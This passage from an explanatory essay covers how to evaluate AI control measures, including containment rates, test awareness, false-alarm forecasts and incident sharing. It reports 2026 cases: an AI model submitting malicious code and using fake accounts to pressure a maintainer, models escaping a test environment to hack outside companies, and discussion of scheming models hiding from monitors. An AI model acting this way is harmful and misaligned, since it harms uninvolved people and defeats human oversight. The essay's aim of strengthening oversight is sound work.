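> chance of harm on a task = chance that the model attacks × (1 − containment rate)

A red team estimates only the containment rate, which is the share of attacks that the control measures contain. Evaluators can estimate the chance that the model attacks by observing its behavior, but that estimate can be unreliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

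Test awareness can still affect a control exercise in two ways. An AI model that plays the attacker may hold back. Less obviously, the assistant may do its ordinary work more carefully than usual if it suspects a test, which could make the measured false-alarm rate too low. If the monitor flags 2 per cent of about 10,000 harmless actions a day in the exercise and 4 per cent afterwards, reviewers will face about 400 false alarms a day instead of 200, and will probably miss more attacks. Organisers can check for this by running the monitor on records of work from before the exercise.

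### A test that reached real people

A model may also behave worse in a test than elsewhere if it thinks nothing in the test is real. This possibility became important in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack into simulated networks. AISI (2026) reports that models took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

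AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the usual safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports 122 runs across seven models, with such actions in only one run by the other six.

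Researchers noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, and within about an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. One safeguard that worked was the judgement of the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part but had rejected the code. Investigators found no resulting harm.

AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident also supports the rule that a control exercise should run on a copy with no internet connection.

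In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation to examine whether the model thought it was attacking real people. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less prominent.

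The replays make it hard to dismiss the incident as an honest misunderstanding, but they do not quite rule that out, because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from whatever guided its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, since a deployed model could mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

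Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater test awareness. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it comes from training, but much of it may not if it comes from test awareness. More tests of the same kind cannot resolve the disagreement, because models would behave well in them under either explanation.

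AISI was measuring hacking skills, not control measures, so nobody had a containment rate that the incident could confirm or refute.

### Do OpenAI's incidents resemble the exercises?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and compromised accounts at four other online services. TechSpot reports that the models had escaped from a closed test environment by using a previously unknown software flaw. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a separate case in which an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

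| | Typical control exercise | OpenAI's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The developer's own code, data and logs | Included other companies' systems |
| Concealment | The red team hides as well as it can | The agents left a lot of evidence |
| Response | The referees may step in | Staff had to decide for themselves to stop the agent |

The resemblance is only partial. The second case is very close to what an exercise should measure, since most of the delay came after detection and an exercise that timed the response could have revealed it in advance. The Hugging Face case shows that the forbidden outcomes in the coding-assistant example, which all concern the company itself, should also include harm to outsiders.

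Concealment is the biggest difference. Rein observes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. A defence that caught every agent in those incidents might still fail against a scheming model that hid its actions.

Publicly known incidents may also make the agents look clumsier than they are. Suppose there are 100 careless incidents and 100 well-hidden ones, and companies notice 90 of the careless ones and 10 of the hidden ones. Then 90 per cent of known incidents would be careless, although half of all incidents were well hidden. Developers should treat known incidents as a minimum standard for any defence and rely on the red team to represent attackers who hide.

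### Building up the evidence

Before putting a defence into use, a developer can write down a forecast and give a copy to an outside auditor. The forecast should name the exact version of the defence and give expected ranges for containment, usefulness and false alarms.

At 10,000 actions a day, a week of real use is enough for the company to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely, provided reviewers correctly decide which flags are harmless. If the forecast from the exercise was 2 per cent and the real rate is 6 per cent, the exercise tasks were probably unrealistic, and the company should trust the containment forecast less as well.

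Containment takes longer to check because the company has to wait for attacks or stage its own. It could have people who had no part in the exercise write harmless attacks, then insert one a week into ordinary work unannounced.

In the earlier example, the forecast for containment was 86 per cent if reviewers did as well as in a busy exercise and 57 per cent if they did as badly as when attacks are rare. The company registers both forecasts and stages 52 attacks over a year, and the defence contains 31 of them, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 46 to 72 per cent, which excludes the higher forecast and includes the lower one.

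The company can also compare forecasts using the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting:

> Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a contained attack and 0 for any other, and a lower score is better. The 86 per cent forecast, from the busy exercise, scores 0.31, and the 57 per cent forecast scores 0.24. Forecasting 50 per cent every time, which requires no knowledge, would score 0.25, so the first forecast was worse than no information and the second was only slightly better. A forecaster can score much better than 0.24 only by predicting which attacks will succeed, so the company should register a separate forecast for each type of attack.

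Staged attacks during live work show whether an exercise result holds up under ordinary staffing, long queues and boredom, but not whether the red team was as good as a real scheming model, because people still write the attacks. Companies that want to compare results need to stage the same attacks, because click rates varied a lot from one phishing email to another.

Replaying real incidents tests a defence against attacks that no organiser invented. AISI's replays examined the model's behaviour, but a developer can also feed the recorded actions from an incident into a sealed copy of its own defence. The developer should use the version that existed before the incident became public, and reviewers who have not read about the incident. Before the replay, people who have seen only the exercise results should predict which incidents the defence will stop. Recorded incidents are mainly those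 that somebody noticed, so a defence should do better against them than against attackers in general. A defence that contained 90 per cent of attacks in its exercise but only half of the replayed incidents would therefore have a serious problem.

No developer is likely to have enough incidents of its own to test how well exercise results predict them, so companies need to share incidents and agree on how to search for them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth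 incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

A company that searched less thoroughly would have reported fewer incidents and seemed safer. Each shared record should therefore include how many transcripts the company searched and how. It should also cover attacks that the defence stopped, because nobody can calculate a containment rate from failures alone. Illinois requires reports only of certain critical incidents, so these will presumably omit most attacks that control measures stop early.
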